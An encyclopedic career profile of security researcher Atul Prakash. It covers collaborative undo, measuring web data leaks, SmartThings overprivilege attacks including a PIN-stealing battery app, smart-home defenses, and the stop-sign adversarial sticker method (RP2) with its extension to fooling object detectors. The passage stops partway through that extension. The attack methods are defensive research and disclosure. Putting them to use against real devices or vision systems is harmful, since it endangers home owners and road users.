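# Atul Prakash: career and research in computer security and machine learning robustness

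## Education, posts at Michigan, and the early work on shared and secure systems

Atul Prakash is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, where he has taught since 1989 and has chaired the Computer Science and Engineering Division since July 2024. Most of his research concerns computer security. He is best known as a co-author of a 2018 study in which stickers on a stop sign caused an image-recognition model to classify it as a speed limit sign. According to his profile page at the Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering, a sign from that research later went on display at the Science Museum in London. He came to machine learning late in his career. Before 2017 he worked first on software that lets several people edit one document over a network, and then on the security of operating systems, phones and smart-home devices.

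### Some basic ideas

An operating system or cloud service decides what each program may do, such as read a file, switch on a camera, or send data to the internet. These permissions are the program's access rights. Overprivilege means that a program has more access rights than it needs, as when a flashlight app can read the phone's contact list. The extra rights do no harm while the program works as intended, but if the program is malicious or an attacker takes it over, the attacker can use every right it has.

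Access rights control whether a program can read data, but not where it sends the data afterward. A calendar app needs to read the calendar and may well need internet access too, and with both it can send the calendar to anyone. Information flow control enforces rules about where data may go once a program has read it. This is hard to do well because a program can copy, compress or encrypt the data before sending it.

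Prakash's later work uses a few terms from machine learning. A classifier is a model that assigns one label to a whole image. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the model gives a wrong answer while a person still reads it correctly. How hard it is to make one depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and can calculate which changes to the image will push the model toward an error. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, so must search by trial and error.

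### Career

According to his CV, Prakash placed fourth among roughly 100,000 candidates in the 1977 entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology. He received a B.Tech. in electrical engineering from IIT Delhi in 1982, then a master's degree (1984) and a doctorate (1989) in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley. His early papers, written with C. V. Ramamoorthy and others, are about how to build large programs. The earliest one listed in dblp, a public computer science bibliography, is a 1984 article on the problems of software engineering. He then worked on Genesis, an environment for developing and maintaining software, and on simulations that run across several computers.

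Michigan hired him as an assistant professor in 1989 and promoted him to associate professor in 1995 and professor in 2001. He spent October 1995 to May 1996 at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, May and June 1999 at GMD-IPSI in Darmstadt, Germany, and September 2017 to February 2018 at Google in Mountain View. The Google visit began just after he and his co-authors released the first version of the stop-sign study.

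From 2012 to 2014, Prakash co-led the design of Michigan's undergraduate data science program. His department cited that work and his research on secure systems when it gave him its Outstanding Achievement Award in 2017. He became senior associate chair of the division in fall 2020 and Richard H. Orenstein Division Chair on July 1, 2024. His research awards include a Distinguished Practical Paper Award at the 2016 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, for an analysis of Samsung's SmartThings platform, and a best paper award at the 2018 IEEE Cybersecurity Development Conference. His web page lists 21 former doctoral students, from 1992 to 2025.

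### Undoing one person's edits

Prakash spent much of his first decade at Michigan on groupware, software that lets several people work on the same document or data at once over a network. In 1990 he and Michael Knister presented DistEdit, a toolkit for building text editors that a group could share. One problem they ran into was the undo command, which looks trivial at first but illustrates why groupware is difficult.

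A typical single-user editor keeps a history list of every operation in order, and undo reverses the last one. In a shared document, someone else may have made the last change. Almost all group editors of the early 1990s had no undo, and most of the exceptions offered a global undo, which reversed the most recent change by any user. In *Undoing Actions in Collaborative Work*, Prakash and Knister (1992) described a way for each user to undo their own changes and leave everyone else's in place. They published the full version, with proofs and a report on how the feature behaved in use, in 1994 as *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*.

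Their example starts with the text "abcd". One user, say Ann, inserts an x at position 4, which gives "abcxd". Another user, Bob, then inserts a y at position 1, which gives "yabcxd". If Ann now issues an undo, reversing the most recent operation would delete Bob's y. The editor can instead search backward for Ann's own last operation, but applying its literal inverse, "delete the character at position 4", would also be wrong. Bob's insertion has moved the x to position 5, so the undo would delete the c and leave the x.

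An editor could also roll back Bob's insertion, remove the x, and replay the insertion. Prakash and Knister objected that Bob might see his work vanish and reappear for no apparent reason, and that replaying it could give a wrong result if his edit depended on hers.

Their solution is to work out what Ann's operation would have been if it had come last. Write S for the original text, A for Ann's insertion, B for Bob's, and ∘ for "then apply". A function called Transpose takes the pair (A, B) and returns a reordered pair (B′, A′) such that

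S ∘ A ∘ B = S ∘ B′ ∘ A′

B′ must also be the operation that Bob's edit would have been if Ann had never made hers. In the example, B′ is still "insert y at position 1", while A′ is "insert x at position 5". Since A′ now comes last, the editor can reverse it by deleting the character at position 5. This leaves "yabcd", the text Bob alone would have produced. If there are more edits after Ann's, the editor repeats the swap past each of them. The real history stays as it was, and the editor adds the deletion at the end like any other operation, so Ann can later undo her undo.

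Ellis and Gibbs had already used similar transformations in 1989 to handle simultaneous edits in group editors. Prakash and Knister applied the reordering of operations to undo and explained when two operations cannot be swapped.

If Ann draws a circle and Bob resizes it, Bob's operation depends on Ann's, so the two cannot be reordered. This is a conflict in the framework, and the application's programmer writes the function that detects it. The editor then does not allow Ann's circle to be undone until someone has undone the resizing. After that, the conflict should no longer block the undo, so the algorithm links every undone operation to its undo and, when such a pair is in the way, drops both from a temporary copy of the history. In the worst case, the running time grows with the square of the number of later operations. A shortcut makes it constant when only one person is editing, which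 Prakash and Knister considered a common case even for group editors.

At about the same time, two other groups proposed a simpler scheme that undoes an operation by running its inverse whenever the current document permits it, ignoring dependencies. Prakash and Knister objected with the example of a circle of radius 6. One operation doubles the radius to 12, and a later one sets it to 4. If a user then undoes the doubling by halving, the radius becomes 2, a size the circle never had. Users would probably find this result hard to understand.

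Deciding what should count as a conflict turned out to be harder than the algorithm. DistEdit at first treated any two edits to the same or neighboring characters as conflicting. The text was always correct when an undo succeeded, but undo failed too often. If Ann deleted a phrase letter by letter and Bob then typed something right after the gap, Ann could restore none of it, because Bob's text blocked undoing her last deletion, which blocked undoing the one before it, and so on back to the first. People working alone had the same problem when they tried to undo the changes in one region of a document.

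So Prakash and Knister loosened the rule, but this produced wrong text. Take "abcd" again and delete the b and then the c. If neighboring edits never conflict, Transpose needs a convention for a deletion and an insertion at the same position. Each of the two natural conventions works for one order of undoing the deletions but produces "acbd" for the other. Both conventions satisfy the equation above, which is why the extra requirement on B′ matters. Prakash and Knister fixed the problem by adding a locator to every operation. A locator marks the exact point of the edit, and locators keep their order even when there is no character between them.

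Some conflicts remain, for instance when Bob modifies a string that Ann created. Prakash and Knister suggested that the editor could offer to undo the conflicting operations as well, but they left open how to present that choice. The proofs guarantee consistent results only if the programmer's functions have the required properties. Prakash and Knister acknowledged that nobody can formally verify the requirement on B′, because it depends on what users expect an edit to mean.

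### The Upper Atmospheric Research Collaboratory

Prakash's groupware research also had a scientific application in the Upper Atmospheric Research Collaboratory, a project to help upper-atmosphere researchers in different places work together electronically. Project members including Robert Clauer, Daniel Atkins and Gary Olson published a first account in 1993, and by 1999 the system ran on the Web.

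His group contributed to the project's software. Prakash and his doctoral students Hyong Sop Shim and Jang Ho Lee wrote the 1999 paper on the system's architecture with five others. In the same years he co-wrote papers on the kind of components such a system needs, including DistView, for applications that keep copies of shared objects on several machines, and Corona, a communication service for groups. The project entered the Smithsonian's permanent collections and was a finalist for the 1998 Smithsonian/Computerworld award for the best science project.

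### From shared workspaces to security

Groupware lets other people's actions take effect on a user's own machine, which raises the question of what those actions should be allowed to access. Prakash worked on this question with his doctoral student Trent Jaeger. In 1994 they wrote about file-system security for computational e-mail, meaning messages that carry programs, and in 1995 about access control for collaboration systems.

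In 1996 Jaeger, Aviel Rubin and Prakash published *Building Systems that Flexibly Control Downloaded Executable Content*, which won the best student paper award at the USENIX Security Symposium. Downloaded executable content is program code that arrives over the network and runs on the recipient's computer, as Java applets did on the early Web. Such code is overprivileged if it runs with all of the recipient's access rights but can do little of use with none, so the system has to choose something in between for each program. A journal article of about fifty pages followed in 1999, with Jochen Liedtke and Nayeem Islam as further co-authors. This work was still directly linked to groupware. Also in 1996, Jaeger and Prakash co-wrote a paper on CBE, a collaboration system whose shared workspaces held several applets at once. Jaeger received his doctorate in 1997 and is now a professor at the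 University of California, Riverside.

Patrick McDaniel, another doctoral student, worked on secure group communication. Two parties who want privacy can agree on one encryption key, but in a group somebody must also decide who may join and whether the key must change when a member leaves. McDaniel, Prakash and Peter Honeyman presented Antigone, a framework for secure group communication, at the USENIX Security Symposium in 1999. A second version came out in 2001, and a system for securely mirroring files used Antigone as its base in 2003. McDaniel and Prakash also studied policy reconciliation, which means finding one security policy that suits parties with different policies. McDaniel finished his doctorate in 2001 and is now a professor at the University of Wisconsin.

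### Measuring leaks in web traffic

With Kevin Borders, who completed his doctorate in 2009 and later founded the company Minware, Prakash began studying data leaving a network. Existing products searched outgoing traffic for known secrets such as credit card numbers, but encryption defeats them because the encrypted data no longer matches the secret. Counting outgoing bytes does not help much either, since ordinary browsing produces so many. In one test, half an hour on a social networking site generated over 1.3 megabytes of requests, enough to hold about 195,000 credit card numbers.

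In 2008 Borders and Prakash, in *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, gave up on recognizing secrets and asked instead how much information could be leaving at all. HTTP is the protocol that browsers use to request web pages. Almost everything in an HTTP request is predictable to someone who has watched the earlier traffic. Formally, let U be the input from the user's side, I the earlier responses from servers, and O the outgoing requests. The browser is then a mapping

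U × I → O

The servers supplied I, and the protocol's rules fix the mapping, so any new information in O must have come from U. The method predicts each request from I and the protocol, and counts only the information it could not predict.

The counting goes field by field:

- Headers such as the browser version count once, and after that only if they change. A cookie counts for nothing if it matches what the server set earlier.
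- A click on one of n links on the current page counts as log₂ n bits, because that is how much a choice among n options can convey. On a page with 64 links that makes 6 bits, however long the web address is.
- Images and scripts that the browser has to load count for nothing if it loads them all in the normal order. Omissions and reorderings do count, since an attacker could use them as a code.
- Text that a user types into a form counts in full. A check box counts as one bit, and an edit to pre-filled text counts only for the difference.

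If malicious software sends requests that no browser would send, the method measures each one's edit distance from the closest expected or recent request, which is the size of the list of changes that turns one into the other. The method therefore doesn't require knowledge of how the attacker hides the data.

Borders and Prakash tried this on six browsing sessions of 30 minutes each.

| Session | Requests | Raw bytes | Bytes counted | Share of raw |
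| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web mail | 508 | 619,661 | 37,218 | 6.01% |
| Sports news | 911 | 1,187,579 | 49,785 | 4.19% |
| News | 547 | 502,208 | 16,582 | 3.30% |
| Shopping | 1,530 | 913,226 | 26,390 | 2.89% |
| Social networking | 1,175 | 1,404,251 | 15,453 | 1.10% |
| Blog | 191 | 108,565 | 351 | 0.32% |

The spread comes mostly from JavaScript and Flash, particularly in advertisements. When a script assembled a web address, the address did not appear as a link on the page, so the method counted all of it as information from the user. In the web mail session, the median request was 5 bytes but the average was 73.3, because a few such requests accounted for most of the total. The blog had no such links, and its requests averaged 1.8 bytes.

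Borders and Prakash presented *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (2009) at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in Oakland, held from May 17 to 20. A patent application for the same approach, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content* (Borders, 2009), was filed on May 19. It describes an improved version that runs a page's scripts in a simulated browser to find the links they create, and reports that the algorithms discounted 98.5% of the bytes in real browsing traffic. The pooled figure for the six 2008 sessions was about 97%, so the unexplained share roughly halved, though the traffic was different. Borders also plotted a working day of office traffic with a 100-kilobyte leak inserted. The leak is barely noticeable in the raw byte count but stands out clearly in the filtered count.

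If the assumptions about timing are correct, the measurement may overstate a leak but never understates it. Timing matters because an attacker can encode data in the pauses between requests, which the 2008 version did not measure. The approach depends on traffic being predictable, and Borders and Prakash noted that it would do little for e-mail, where most of the information is in a message body that can contain anything. Even on the Web, a patient attacker could still leak some data, since the 15,453 bytes left over from the social networking session could hold roughly 2,100 credit card numbers.

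## Security of smart-home platforms

By 2015 several companies were selling systems that connect a home's locks, lights, alarms and ovens and let outside programmers write apps to control them. Security researchers had mostly examined single devices and the radio protocols that link them. Prakash, his doctoral student Earlence Fernandes, and Jaeyeon Jung of Microsoft Research studied the software platform that runs the apps. They chose Samsung's SmartThings, which had 521 apps, compared with 204 for its nearest rival. They presented the results in 2016 in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*.

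### How SmartThings gave apps access

In a SmartThings home, a hub communicates with the devices by radio. The owner installs apps from a phone, and the apps run in Samsung's cloud. For each device, the cloud also runs a device handler, a program that translates an app's commands into the device's own protocol.

An app's access to devices depends on capabilities, which are bundles of commands and readable values. The lock capability, for example, contains the commands "lock" and "unlock" and the lock's current state. An app requests capabilities, the phone lists the devices that support them, and the owner picks from the list.

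Fernandes and colleagues found two design flaws that cause overprivilege. First, the bundles are too coarse. An app that locks the door at 9 p.m. also gets the power to unlock it, and its developer has no way to ask for less. Second, once the owner picks a device, the app gets all of that device's capabilities, including ones it never requested. The standard handler for one common type of lock had seven capabilities, so an app that asked only to read the battery level could also open the door and set PIN codes.

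Device handlers announced changes by sending events, and an app with any access to a device could also read all of its events. An app that knew only the device's 128-bit identifier could read them without any permission. Apps could also forge events, because the platform did not check where an event came from.

### Measuring overprivilege from outside

SmartThings ran the apps on its own servers and did not release the platform's code. But most developers had shared their source code on a public market, and the researchers found unpublished web addresses that let them download it in bulk. They obtained the code for 499 of the 521 apps, along with 132 device handlers.

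They also needed to know what each capability contained, and the documentation listed only 66 of the 93 commands. So they generated 64 dummy device handlers, one per capability, and queried the platform's compiler about each. A program then read every app's source code and recorded what the app used. For the two flaws, overprivilege is whatever remains in these differences:

- {requested commands and values} − {used commands and values}
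- {granted capabilities} − {used capabilities}

The second difference depends on the owner's choice of device, which the researchers could not determine from the source code. They assumed compatible handlers with the fewest capabilities, so their count is a lower bound.

The first flaw affected 276 apps (55%) and the second 213 (43%). 68 apps were already using capabilities they had never requested. One of them, a wake-up app that slowly brightens the lights, also changed their color if it could. Apps like this make the flaw harder to fix, since a stricter platform would break them.

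### The battery monitor that steals a PIN

To show what an attacker could do, the researchers wrote an app that reports the battery levels of devices around the home. It works like this:

1. The app requests only the battery capability. The owner installs it and picks the door lock as one of the devices to monitor.
2. The app subscribes to the lock's "codeReport" events, for which it needs no further permission.
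3. The owner sets a new PIN, using a separate app for managing the lock.
4. The lock confirms the change, and its handler sends out a codeReport event that contains the PIN in plain text.
5. The battery app reads the PIN and texts it to the attacker. SmartThings let any app send text messages to any number.

Someone reading the app's source code could easily miss the theft. The code appears to send battery levels to a charting website, but the website's responses determine which event the app watches and how it sends the data. By changing those responses, the attacker makes the same code steal PINs.

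To find out whether people would install such an app, the researchers described it to 22 SmartThings users without mentioning security. Seventeen were interested in installing it, 20 would have let it monitor the door lock, and only three thought it could send door codes to a remote server. The survey was small and the installation hypothetical, but the participants were smart-home enthusiasts, who presumably understood the system better than most owners.

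The other three attacks planted a new PIN in a lock, switched off vacation mode, and set off a false carbon monoxide alarm.

The researchers planted a PIN without a malicious app by exploiting an existing SmartThings app that let users lock and unlock doors from an Android phone. Its developer had left a secret key in the Android app's code. With that key, an attacker could send the victim a link to the real SmartThings login page and receive an access token once the victim logged in. The SmartThings app ran any command name it received, so the researchers sent it the command for setting a PIN. The app was able to set PINs only because of the second flaw.

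The last two attacks used forged events and needed no capabilities. One used a single line of code to disable vacation mode, which turns lights on and off so that an empty house looks occupied. The other set off a false alarm by forging a carbon monoxide reading, which caused a legitimate alarm app to sound the siren.

### Disclosure and response

The researchers reported the flaws to SmartThings on December 17, 2015. In January the company said it would strengthen its access tokens by April and consider the other attacks in future releases. In April it said a dedicated team was now checking new and published apps for commands taken directly from web requests, and that it was working to limit apps to the access they needed. The researchers rechecked a few weeks before May 2 and could still steal and plant PINs, according to Moore (2016) in *'Smart home' security flaws found in popular system*,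 a University of Michigan news release of that date.

Prakash told Moore that SmartThings was "okay to use as a hobby right now" but that he wouldn't use it where security was paramount. He compared its permissions to letting someone change the lightbulb in your office and finding that they also have access to your filing cabinets. He also said the flaws were hard to fix because they were spread over several layers of software.

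App review can catch some malicious or careless apps, but it does not change how capabilities are designed. Fernandes and colleagues reported a call with the SmartThings team on May 2, 2016 about possibly redesigning capabilities. SmartThings has since retired the app platform they studied.

### FlowFence: controlling where data goes

Prakash's group also designed its own fixes. The first was *FlowFence* (Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues, 2016), an information flow control system for apps that run on a home hub.

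With FlowFence, a developer splits an app into two parts. Functions that handle sensitive data, called quarantined modules, run in sandboxes, isolated processes that can communicate only through FlowFence. The rest of the app controls which modules run but cannot read the data. When a module finishes, the rest of the app receives an opaque handle, a reference that it can pass to another module but cannot open.

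FlowFence labels data at its source and tracks the labels. Suppose an app opens the door when it recognizes a face, and also reports to a website whether the door is open. Camera images have the label C and the door's state has the label D. The face-recognition module reads both, so its output gets the combined label

{C} ∪ {D} = {C, D}

The policy for this app lets both C and D flow to the lock, but only D to the internet. The face-recognition module can therefore open the door, and a module that has read only the door's state can send its report. FlowFence blocks any module that has read the camera from sending data to the internet. Similarly, it could let a battery monitor read the lock's events but stop it from texting the PIN, if the lock's software labels the PIN as sensitive.

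The runtime overhead was modest. Each sandbox used 2.7 megabytes of memory, and the face-recognition app took 4.9% longer to unlock the door. Converting apps required more substantial work. One developer took five days to convert three apps, which grew from an average of 232 lines of code to 332.

FlowFence keeps its overhead low by not tracking what happens inside a module. Everything that comes out of a module gets the labels of everything that went in, so harmless output will be blocked if a developer puts too much into one module. A module could also leak data by varying how long it takes to run, which FlowFence is not designed to prevent. If an app requests a flow that the data's source has not already allowed, the hub's owner must decide whether to approve it.

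### ContexIoT and Tyche: better permissions

A different approach is to improve the permissions themselves. An ordinary permission lets an app unlock the door at any time, though this may be fine when the owner comes home and alarming at 3 a.m. *ContexIoT* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a project that included Fernandes, Rahmati and Prakash, tied permissions to context. It automatically patches apps to collect information about the circumstances of a sensitive action they are about to take, so that the user can consider those circumstances when deciding whether to allow it.

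Most of the work falls to the user, who has to read the information and make a sensible decision. Requests at the moment of use are also awkward in a home, because a hub may have no screen and the owner's phone may be elsewhere.

*Tyche* (Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) still has users approve an app's access at installation, but they approve it by level of risk. It builds on an observation in the SmartThings study that commands with similar functions can carry very different risks. Turning an oven on can start a fire, while turning it off at worst leaves food uncooked. Tyche therefore sorts each device's operations into low, medium and high risk. Locking a door is medium risk and unlocking it is high risk, so an auto-lock app can request medium-risk access without gaining the ability to unlock the door.

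SmartThings did not let outsiders define new capabilities, so Tyche rewrites the app. The developer adds a risk level to each permission request, and Tyche inserts code that checks every operation against that level.

To set the levels, three security experts rated 146 operations, and a clustering algorithm divided them into three groups. The researchers also recruited 400 people online to rate the operations, and kept 210 after filtering out careless answers. These users' ratings had a correlation of 0.6 with the experts' when they saw only a description of each operation, and 0.75 when they also saw how someone could misuse it. Rahmati and colleagues concluded that users and experts judge risk similarly. That seems right for the ranking, but users were far more cautious. The better-informed users' ratings put 69 operations in the high-risk group, compared with 26 for the experts.

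Tyche reduces overprivilege but does not eliminate it. When the researchers converted three existing apps to Tyche, the apps kept working with 60% less access to high-risk operations on average. Three apps is a very small sample, however, and access barely fell for one of them. That app switches devices off to save energy, and because switching off a refrigerator or life-support equipment is also high risk, it kept the power to switch devices on as well. The raters were all adults, and Rahmati and colleagues noted that being locked out may be much more serious for a child or an elderly person.

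### When the platform itself is the attacker

App permissions do not help if an attacker takes over the platform that enforces them. The group studied this problem in trigger-action platforms such as IFTTT, which run rules like "if the smoke alarm goes off, turn off the oven" across a user's accounts and devices. IFTTT holds an access token for each connected account to run these rules. It had 11 million users, so anyone who broke in could have controlled many accounts and devices.

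In *Decoupled-IFTTT*, Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017) first measured how much access IFTTT's tokens gave. They could not see IFTTT's own tokens, so they obtained equivalent ones for their test accounts. They tried each function of a service with a valid token and then with a deliberately broken one, and compared the error messages to see which functions the valid token allowed. Of the 24 services they tested in depth, 18 gave IFTTT more access than its rules could use. For example, an attacker with the Google Drive token could delete a user's files, although no IFTTT rule could delete files.

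Narrower tokens would help only partly. A thief who steals a token that can only turn off the oven can still turn it off at any time. In the final version of the work, *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018) required the platform to prove that the smoke alarm had gone off.

In their design, the powerful tokens stay in an app on the user's own phone. When the user creates a rule, the phone uses them to obtain two narrow tokens, one for the smoke alarm's service and one for the oven's, and gives only these to the platform. The user does not have to approve anything extra. When the alarm goes off, its service sends the platform a message of the form

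[time, lifetime, trigger name, trigger data, user ID, signature]

The platform forwards this signed message to the oven's service with the narrow token. The oven's service checks that the signature is genuine, that the message is fresh, and that the trigger, the user and the requested action all match the rule. The platform cannot forge the message because it lacks the alarm service's signing key. For the same reason, when a picture is sent from one account to another, the platform cannot replace it with malware.

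Some rules have a condition, such as "if the temperature is above 80 degrees". A compromised platform could fetch a genuine signed reading of 70 degrees and trigger the action anyway. The service that performs the action therefore checks the condition too.

The researchers compared their prototype with a minimal imitation of IFTTT. The prototype added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule, and its throughput was 2.5% lower, at 94.03 requests per second instead of 96.46. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either measurement, so the true effect on throughput may well be about zero.

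Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. The platform's cloud software can stay the same, but each online service has to change its own, if only by a line of code per function. Users must also trust the app on their phone. An attacker who compromises the platform can still spy on the data that passes through it or stop rules from running. In an independent project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Schoettler, Thompson and colleagues (2020) later designed *Walnut*, a trigger-action platform that also keeps the data confidential.

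Fernandes and Rahmati both completed their doctorates in 2017. Fernandes went to the University of Washington and was an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison by 2020. He is now at the University of California, San Diego. Rahmati joined Samsung Research America and then became an assistant professor at Stony Brook University. Jung had also moved to Samsung by 2017.

### Is any of this new?

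In the 2017 essay *Internet of Things Security Research: A Rehash of Old Ideas or New Intellectual Challenges?*, Fernandes, Rahmati, Prakash and another of his doctoral students, Kevin Eykholt, considered whether smart-home security is mostly old problems in new devices. They argued that the basic principles carry over from ordinary computers but can be hard to apply, and that physical devices also make some new defenses possible.

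Software updates are an example of the first point. They matter, but a factory may have to stop production to install one, and a sensor inside a concrete bridge may be out of reach and have power only some of the time. Similarly, operating systems normally rely on special hardware to keep programs from interfering with each other, and very small devices often lack that hardware.

The new defenses rely on physical processes being predictable. A garage door takes a certain time to close and makes a characteristic noise. If the system sends the command to close and a nearby microphone picks up no sound, something has failed or someone is interfering. Most connected devices also do only one job, which should make unusual network traffic easier to spot than on a general-purpose computer.

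The objection is partly right. A follow-up article, *New Problems and Solutions in IoT Security and Privacy* (2019), acknowledged that prominent incidents such as the Mirai attack depended largely on familiar weaknesses like default passwords. Most of the group's fixes also adapt older ideas. FlowFence builds on earlier information flow systems, and the trigger-action design adapts ideas from Kerberos, a long-established login protocol. Tyche is perhaps the most novel, since it relies on differences in risk between physical actions.

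The 2017 essay also warned briefly that as machine-learning algorithms take control of physical processes, ways of fooling them will become safety problems. Its example was an altered image that makes a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a yield sign. Prakash and his three co-authors left the details to other work, but within a few months all four were co-authors of the stop-sign study.

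## The stop-sign experiments and the move into machine learning

Fernandes was a postdoctoral researcher in the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, which Tadayoshi Kohno co-directed. According to UW Tech Policy Lab's *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017), the stop-sign team consisted of Prakash, Eykholt, Fernandes, Rahmati, Kohno, the Washington doctoral student Ivan Evtimov, and Bo Li and Dawn Song from Berkeley. Kohno and his colleagues had shown in 2010 and 2011 that attackers could break into a car's computers remotely. Li and Song had already published on attacks against machine learning models.

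In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) targeted road signs partly because an attacker who cannot get into a car's computers can still alter what its camera sees. They released a first version of the paper in July 2017 and presented the final one in 2018 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. By then Chaowei Xiao, also of Michigan, had joined as a ninth author.

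It was unclear whether such an attack would work. Other researchers had printed adversarial examples and successfully photographed them, but only under fairly stable conditions. Also in July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a change of distance or angle would usually defeat the attack. They tested YOLO, an object detector, which is a model that finds and labels the objects in a scene. With one attack method, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs from half a meter away, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 meters the figures were 27% and 28%, so the attack made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make an example that worked from most viewpoints.

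### Computing the stickers

An attacker targeting a single digital image looks for a small change to it, called a perturbation, that makes the model output a wrong label the attacker chose. This is known as targeted misclassification. A perturbation for a real sign must also stay within the sign, work from many positions, and still work after printing.

The team's algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, searches for the perturbation δ that makes this total as small as possible:

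λ‖M · δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ)), y′)]

The symbols mean the following:

- M is the mask, a grid the size of the model's input, with ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M confines the change to the sticker shapes.
- ‖M · δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, where p selects the way of measuring it. The number λ sets how heavily size counts.
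- NPS, the non-printability score, is a penalty for colors that a printer cannot reproduce.
- xᵢ is one image of the sign, drawn from a collection X that covers many viewing conditions. E is the average over such images.
- Tᵢ fits the perturbation to that image. If the sign is rotated in xᵢ, Tᵢ rotates the stickers too.
- f is the model under attack, and y′ is the label the attacker wants, such as "Speed Limit 45".
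- J is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from y′.

This is a white-box attack. It lowers the total by making many small adjustments to δ. Because the last term is an average, a pattern that works only from ten feet straight ahead scores badly.

To produce the images in X, the researchers photographed real signs at different distances and angles and in different light, then varied the pictures digitally by cropping them, changing the brightness and applying spatial transformations. Similar work at the time used only digital changes, which can miss some effects of real cameras and light.

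They borrowed the printing penalty from a study of eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition. For each color in the perturbation, it multiplies together the distances from that color to every printable color, and then adds up the results:

NPS = Σ Π |p̂ − p|

Here p̂ runs over the colors used and p over the printable colors. If a color is exactly printable, one of its distances is zero, so its product is zero and it adds no penalty.

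The position of the mask mattered. To find a good one, the researchers first ran the search with a mask covering the whole sign, using a measure of size (p = 1) that favors concentrating the change in a few places. They then placed sticker-shaped masks on the areas where this showed the model was most vulnerable, and ran the search again with p = 2. They printed the resulting pattern, cut it out and stuck it on the sign. They left the stickers visible but shaped them like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs.

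### Photographs and drive-by tests

No standard test existed for such attacks, so the team designed a two-stage test. In the first stage, they photographed each stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off center. An attack counted as successful only if the model assigned the attacker's label to the altered sign and correctly classified a clean sign from the same position.

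In the second stage, the researchers mounted a phone camera on a car, started recording about 250 feet from the sign, and drove toward it at up to 20 miles per hour. They classified every tenth frame. They reasoned that a self-driving car would probably also skip frames and take a majority vote, so an attack has to fool the classifier in most of those frames but not all.

The researchers built two road-sign classifiers. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on the 17 most common signs in an American dataset, reached 91% accuracy on test images. GTSRB-CNN, trained on a German dataset, reached 95.7%. The researchers had no German stop signs for their physical tests, so they replaced the stop signs in the German dataset with American ones. They also attacked Inception-v3, a ready-made classifier for everyday objects, by putting stickers on a microwave and a coffee mug.

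| Altered object | Model | Attacker's label | Still photos | Drive-by frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign, full poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, "LOVE" and "HATE" graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stop sign, abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
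| Right-turn sign, poster over the arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | not reported |
| Microwave, one sticker | Inception-v3 | Phone | 90% | not reported |
| Coffee mug, sticker | Inception-v3 | Cash machine | 71.4% | not reported |

The well-known 100% success rate for the black and white stickers comes from 15 viewing positions, and the margin was narrow at some of them. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN assigned 37% confidence to Speed Limit 45 and 31% to Stop. Its average confidence in the wrong label was about 62%. The graffiti attack failed at five positions, four of them at 5 feet.

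Some attacks that failed to produce the intended label still made the model misclassify the object. The model never recognized the altered right-turn sign, and when it did not output Stop, it output Yield or Added Lane. It also classified none of the mug pictures as a mug.

Eykholt and colleagues left black-box attacks as an open question, which Prakash's group took up later with a system called GRAPHITE.

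### The dispute over object detectors

Before each classification, the researchers had cropped the image to the sign by hand. A car's software must first find the sign in a whole street scene. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the original researchers' pictures and videos, and reported the results in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found every altered sign in the pictures, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones.

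Lu and colleagues thought that the cropping explained much of the original result. If every picture is cut tightly around the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, a sign at 40 feet looks much like a blurrier version of one at 5 feet, so robustness to distance means little. A detector also draws its boxes imprecisely, so the stickers appear in a slightly different place within the box each time, and the detector can use the sign's surroundings as evidence. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, not that detectors were immune.

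They were right that the first study had not shown an attack on anything like a car's vision system. But the effect did not depend entirely on careful cropping. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in the picture, the stickers made LISA-CNN give the chosen label 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%.

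Prakash's team cooperated with its critics, supplying full-resolution videos and commenting on their manuscript. The team first replied in December with *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), which reported new stickers designed for YOLO. In the team's video, YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close, which the team argued would probably be too late to brake. Florian Tramèr of Stanford had joined the team for this work.

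The full reply was *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). The version of YOLO they attacked divides the image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to suppress it in 1,805 boxes. The researchers changed RP2 in three ways:

1. The new loss is the highest probability of a stop sign in any box. The search lowers that maximum until it falls below the level at which YOLO reports an object.
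2. The search moves and rotates the sign at random in every round. Early versions had failed as soon as the sign moved from its original place in the image.
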